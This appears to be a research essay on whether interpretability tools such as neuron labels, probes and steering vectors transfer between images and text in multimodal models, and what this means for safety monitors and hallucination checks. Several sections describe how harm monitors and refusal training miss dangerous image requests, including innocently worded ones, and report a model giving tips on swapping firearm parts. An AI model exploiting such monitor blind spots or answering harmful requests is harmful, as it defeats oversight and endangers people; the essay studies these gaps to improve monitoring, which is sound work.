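Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that activates on pictures of horses and very few other pictures, and labels it "horse". Later, the model is writing a story with no image in its input, and the neuron activates after "The knight climbed onto his". The auditor concludes that the model is representing a horse and is about to mention it.

The auditor has observed only that the neuron activates on horse pictures and that it is active now. To conclude that the model is representing a horse, the auditor has to assume that the neuron responds to horses in text as it does in pictures. To predict the word "horse", the auditor also has to assume that the neuron makes that word more likely. These assumptions can fail in several ways:

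| What the neuron is really like | What happens in the story | The auditor's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| In text, it responds to anyone climbing onto anything | It activates before "ladder" as well | Reporting a horse that the model isn't representing |
| In text, it doesn't respond to horses | It stays inactive while the model writes "horse" | Concluding that the model isn't representing a horse |
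| It responds to horses in both, but promotes "saddle" | It activates without making "horse" more likely | Being right about the horse but wrong about the word |
| It responds to horses in both and promotes "horse", but other neurons outweigh it | It activates, and the model writes "donkey" | Treating one contribution as the outcome |

One SAE feature in Qwen2.5-VL responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. An auditor who had labeled it from images alone would report pugs whenever the model read "umpire". A neuron that responds to a concept in images but not in text could do more harm. If the concept were dangerous, an auditor relying on that neuron could wrongly conclude that it was absent when the model was reading about it.

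### Does a detector trained on text work on images?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to detect harmful requests. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) names the need for labelled examples as the method's main drawback. Pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect are much easier to produce than pairs of images that do, so it would be convenient to train a probe on text and use it on images.

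*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) comes close to testing this. It pairs photographs with images of their written class names, in many fonts, sizes and backgrounds, and tests whether classifiers' ability to recognise the categories transfers between the two. In CLIP, this transfer appeared only in the deepest layers, after those where photographs and written words were each recognisable separately. In DINO and MAE, two vision encoders trained without captions, transfer stayed close to the baseline. So transfer seems to depend on how the encoder was trained. However, the words entered the network as pixels, and the experiment did not involve a language model, so typed text might not give the same result.

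Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a monitor for harmful prompts on top of a model's own activations. They first looked for the layer where an image and its caption have the most similar representations, compared with mismatched pairs:

$$U = \operatorname{mean}_i \cos(e_i, l_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, l_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $l_i$ is the vector for its caption. In the vision-language model Molmo-7B, this score peaked at layer 22 of 28. A classifier trained on that layer detected harmful image prompts with 88.31% accuracy.

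This result shows that a monitor can work on images if its training includes images. It doesn't show that text and images share a representation of harm, because Verma and colleagues trained the image classifier on images paired with questions, so it never had to transfer from text. The accuracy may also be a poor guide to false alarms, because the image test sets appear to consist of harmful prompts, and a classifier that called everything harmful would do very well on them.

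A vision-language model's safety training, which should make it refuse harmful requests in any form, can also work less reliably on images than on text. In a pilot test reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the hazard was in the text, but to only 53.3% when it was in the image.

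Xiao and colleagues then paired the same unsafe image with two questions that had the same intent, one openly harmful and one innocently worded. In Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, the two versions were close together along a direction for the content of the request but far apart along a direction for refusal. A monitor that used the refusal direction would therefore tend to miss the innocently worded request.

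The team suggests that the models attend too little to the dangerous part of the image. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens, while harmful image tokens received 2.98% of the attention to image tokens. But an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so each image token would get a smaller share even if the model used the image well.

Part of a probe's failure could come simply from a badly placed threshold. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, examined UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In its middle layers, the averages for happy and sad images lay close together, while the average for happy sentences was over ten times as far away. Yet the direction from sad to happy was similar in images and text, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. (Random directions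 would have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.)

We can work out what this could do to a probe. Suppose a probe trained on sentences computes $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$ and answers "happy" if the score is positive. For an image, the distance between the two regions adds the same constant to every score:

$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{image}} - \mu_{\text{text}})$$

Here the two $\mu$ are the average vectors for images and text. Suppose the average sad sentence scores −1, the average happy one scores +1, and the constant is 5. If $w$ points along the sad-to-happy direction in text, and the sad-to-happy direction in images has the same length and a cosine of 0.47 with it, the average sad image scores about 4.5 and the average happy image about 5.5. The probe then classifies nearly every image as happy, though it still ranks the images in the right order. A few labelled images would be enough to correct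 the threshold, but the gap between happy and sad would still be less than half as large as in text.

A transfer test can also fail because the model couldn't make out the input. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) presented 24 new facts to Qwen2.5-Omni as text and as synthetic speech, and used the logit lens to find the layer where the answer became readable. It found no gap between the layers for text and clear speech, but garbled speech produced a spurious one. In small open models, it found no gap for images either. These tests presented the same information in different forms and did not use pictures of objects.

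Even a probe that works perfectly may tell us only what is in the image. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attached irrelevant images to questions and trained probes on the projector's output. Across 13 models, the probes identified which of 20 categories the irrelevant image belonged to with 74.4% to 78.5% accuracy. They identified the category the question was about only 5.5% to 7.2% of the time, close to the 5% expected from guessing. This is expected because the projector processes the image without the question, but it means a probe can accurately detect a horse that has nothing to do with the answer.

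### Can directions from text change how a model handles images?

Steering across modalities gives clearer evidence, though the results conflict. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make LLaVA-NeXT describe an image of one ImageNet class as if it showed another. They averaged the model's activations over images of each class, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference at every image token. This often worked. For example, when they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

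They then derived the directions from text instead. One method subtracted the unembedding vectors of the two class names, and the other subtracted the activations the names produced as input. Neither worked better than random vectors. So LLaVA-NeXT has directions for these objects that affect its descriptions, but the directions derived from the objects' names did not have the same effect.

Rajaram and colleagues suggest that image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, when the model no longer uses them for the caption. They report that setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. But coherence is a poor test of whether the model still uses those tokens, because a fluent description of the wrong object is still coherent. In the related model LLaVA 1.5, blocking attention to an object's patches did the most damage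 in layers 15 to 24, so image tokens in later layers may matter more than the coherence scores suggest.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a more positive result. They took directions from text-only language models and applied them to vision-language models built from those same language models. In one example, they gave PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange image and added a "red" direction to the image tokens. As they increased the direction's strength, the model's answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

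For their main experiments, they used directions for broader abilities. To get one for spatial relations, they averaged the activations at words that express such relations and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. They then tested the steered models on questions about where objects are in an image:

| Model | No steering | Text tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered |
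|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement came from steering the text tokens, so the direction may have helped the models process the question without changing how they represented the image. If the test set had 150 questions, which fits all the percentages, steering only the image tokens gained at most five correct answers in any model and lost one in PaliGemma2-10B. The colour example is therefore better evidence than the accuracy scores that a direction from text can change how a model handles an image.

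The strongest evidence of transfer comes from Zeng and colleagues, who used three models that generate text and images with the same weights. For each concept, they built 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of edited images, and averaged the differences within each kind. They added the resulting directions to the tokens the models were generating and measured how much of the usual effect a transferred direction recovered:

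$$\text{recovery}_{\text{image}} = \frac{\text{effect of the text direction on images}}{\text{effect of the image direction on images}}$$

The measure for text swaps the two roles. In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84% for images and 74% for text. In the other two models, the text directions steered images even better than the image directions did, mainly because the image directions worked poorly.

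These averages combine very different results for different concepts. Across models and layers, directions for emotion recovered 95% both from text to images and from images to text. For size, the text direction worked fully on images, but the image direction recovered only 32% on text. Directions for left and right hardly transferred.

A direction can also transfer from text to images but need a different label there. When Zeng and colleagues applied a direction for formal language to images, people appeared in more formal clothes and rooms became more luxurious. A researcher who knew the direction only as "formal language" would have had trouble predicting the clothes. A direction for English versus French added mansard roofs and a vintage car.

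These studies probably disagree for several reasons. The three models in the most positive study can generate images, unlike ordinary captioning models, and the study derived its directions from many examples rather than from two class names. It also tested properties such as age and cleanness, whereas Rajaram and colleagues tested kinds of object. Their negative result is the most relevant to a concept like "horse" in a captioning model. The results for the audio models described earlier fall in between, since directions from text steered them towards the right animal in only 12 of 27 cases.

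Xiao and colleagues used steering to repair the safety problem they had found. They subtracted the average activation on dangerous image requests that the model had answered from the average on harmful text that it had refused:

$$v = \mu_{\text{refused text}} - \mu_{\text{answered image}}$$

Adding $v$ to the image requests made the model more inclined to refuse them. At certain layers, it affected harmless requests much less, so the method could be useful. But the result is weak evidence that a text direction transfers to images, because $v$ was computed partly from the image requests. By construction, adding $v$ at full strength moves their average exactly onto the average for refused text at that layer and position. We would expect this to increase refusals even if text and images shared no direction for danger.

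### Can internal evidence flag words the image doesn't support?

If a caption mentions a horse but no horse neuron was active on the image, the word may be a hallucination. How useful this simple check is depends on how often the chosen neurons stay inactive when the object is in the image.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 object words, of which 100 are hallucinated. The matching neuron is silent for 80 of the hallucinated objects, but also for 270 of the 900 real ones, because other neurons detected those. The check then flags 350 words, and only 23% of the flags are correct. If a detector that combined many neurons was also silent for 80 hallucinated objects but missed only 45 real ones, it would flag 125 words, and 64% of the flags would be correct. So a neuron that is one of several horse detectors makes a poor check, even if it responds only to horses.

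Other checks don't use concept labels. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses classifiers trained to separate hallucinated content from correct content, and reports that even a simple probe on a model's hidden states outperformed several other detection methods. When the type of data changed, however, the simple probe's performance on one benchmark fell by 32.4%, presumably because it had learned signs of hallucination that were specific to its training examples. The study's own method was more stable.

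*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) finds that, during ordinary processing, a model settles on truthful and hallucinated words at different depths in the network. It also compares caption words with the model's state at the last input token, just before the caption begins, on the hypothesis that this state summarises the relevant image content. But the state may also reflect objects the model associates with the scene, so for an image of a kitchen without a microwave, it could still be close to "microwave".

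A more basic limit is that the image evidence itself can be wrong. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked vision-language models whether objects had attributes they lacked, such as a colour or material. Across 10,791 such questions, a measure of how strongly the image favoured "yes" explained the false answers better than the model's preference without a real image. A check for internal evidence of the attribute would find it and accept the false answer. The study covers attributes, but some hallucinated objects also come from misread parts of an image, and a check for missing evidence would accept those too.

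Internal checks are best suited to words that the model added from context. They can show that a word has no support in the activations, but to find out whether the activations are right, someone has to compare them with the image.

### Why inconsistent neurons might not matter

The discussion so far could give single neurons too much importance. A model may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, each responding only slightly. Suppose 400 neurons each rise by 0.2 standard deviations when a picture shows a horse, with independent noise. Using one neuron to detect the horse gives an accuracy of only 54%. The sum of all 400 rises by 80, while its noise has a standard deviation of 20, so a threshold of 40 gives an accuracy of about 98%.

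Now suppose that only half of these neurons respond to horses in text. The other 200 would fail a test of consistency. But the sum would still rise by 40 in text, which is two standard deviations, and a threshold of 20 would identify horses with 84% accuracy. A researcher who tested neurons one by one might conclude that the model has no shared concept of a horse, even though a sum over the same neurons would reveal one.

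In real models, no single unit seems to hold the whole concept, even for something as definite as an ImageNet class. Rajaram and colleagues rebuilt their steering directions for ImageNet classes from SAE features and needed about 20 features to reproduce most of a direction's effect. Rebuilding the directions from individual neurons worked less well.

Multimodal models may also represent text and images similarly at much earlier layers than studies of individual units suggest. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 and subtracted the average for other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its representation at that layer pointed in a similar direction. If text and images had nothing in common at that layer, the resulting image should look like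 noise.

GPT-5, which had no part in making the images, tried to identify them when told the category. From the first layer, it recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. This is direct evidence of alignment, and Wybitul and colleagues argue that these rates are a lower bound, because the search can fail to find a suitable image even when one exists.

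The category hint helped a great deal, though. There are only four seasons, so a guess would be right about a quarter of the time, and without hints only animals were reliably recognisable. The method also shows only that *some* image matches the word, not that ordinary photographs of Jupiter do. Still, these results and the steering results together make it hard to argue from inconsistent neurons that a model has no shared concepts.

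Another reason to discount some inconsistent neurons is that a neuron can activate without affecting the model's output. If ablating a neuron leaves the caption unchanged, its odd response to text may not help explain how the model writes. Rajaram and colleagues make the same point about probes, which can find directions that the model does not use.

### Why they still matter to a monitor

These arguments are good reasons not to judge a whole model by its individual neurons. But a monitor's mistakes depend on the particular neurons or direction it uses and on its threshold, because it doesn't have access to "the model's concept of a horse".

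In the example with 400 neurons, a monitor that kept its image threshold of 40 would miss half of the horses in text, although the population represents them well. A monitor that used a single neuron from the inconsistent half would detect none of them. To use the shared concept, a monitor's designers would have to test on text to learn which neurons to combine and where to set the threshold for text.

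A similar gap appears in the 200 unsafe answers that Xiao and colleagues examined. In 63% of them, the model responded to the dangerous content without recognising the danger. In one case, it identified the pictured object as a firearm and then gave tips on swapping its parts. The information was in the model, but it did not trigger the mechanism that normally leads to a refusal. Editing has the same weakness, since a fact changed through text questions in LLaVA often stayed unchanged when the question came with a picture.

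For monitoring, it also matters less whether the model uses the neuron. A neuron with no effect on the caption could still be a reliable detector if it responded to horses in every form. An inconsistent neuron misleads anyone relying on it, even if ablating it changes nothing. To explain or change what the model writes, however, one must know whether the neuron affects it.

### What researchers should measure

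A neuron's label should specify the kind of input it was based on. Researchers who want to use the label for both images and text need to collect examples of each separately, so that the description of one does not influence the description of the other. They should also report, for images and for text, how often the neuron misses the concept and how often it responds when the concept is absent. If a detector ranks new inputs correctly but its threshold is wrong, researchers can correct the threshold with a small labelled sample. If the ranking is wrong, they need to retrain the detector.

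The effect on the output needs its own entry, because neither response predicts it. That entry should come from an intervention, such as the ablation test described earlier. Researchers should report steering results separately for image tokens and text tokens.

Such a record would be incomplete for the horse detector in GPT-J (unit 2019 in layer 14). The entry for images would be that the neuron's activity partly matched the outline of a horse. The entry for output would list the words that the neuron's weights favour, with a note that they don't come from ablating the neuron alone. The entry for text should stay empty until someone has measured the neuron's activity on sentences about horses.
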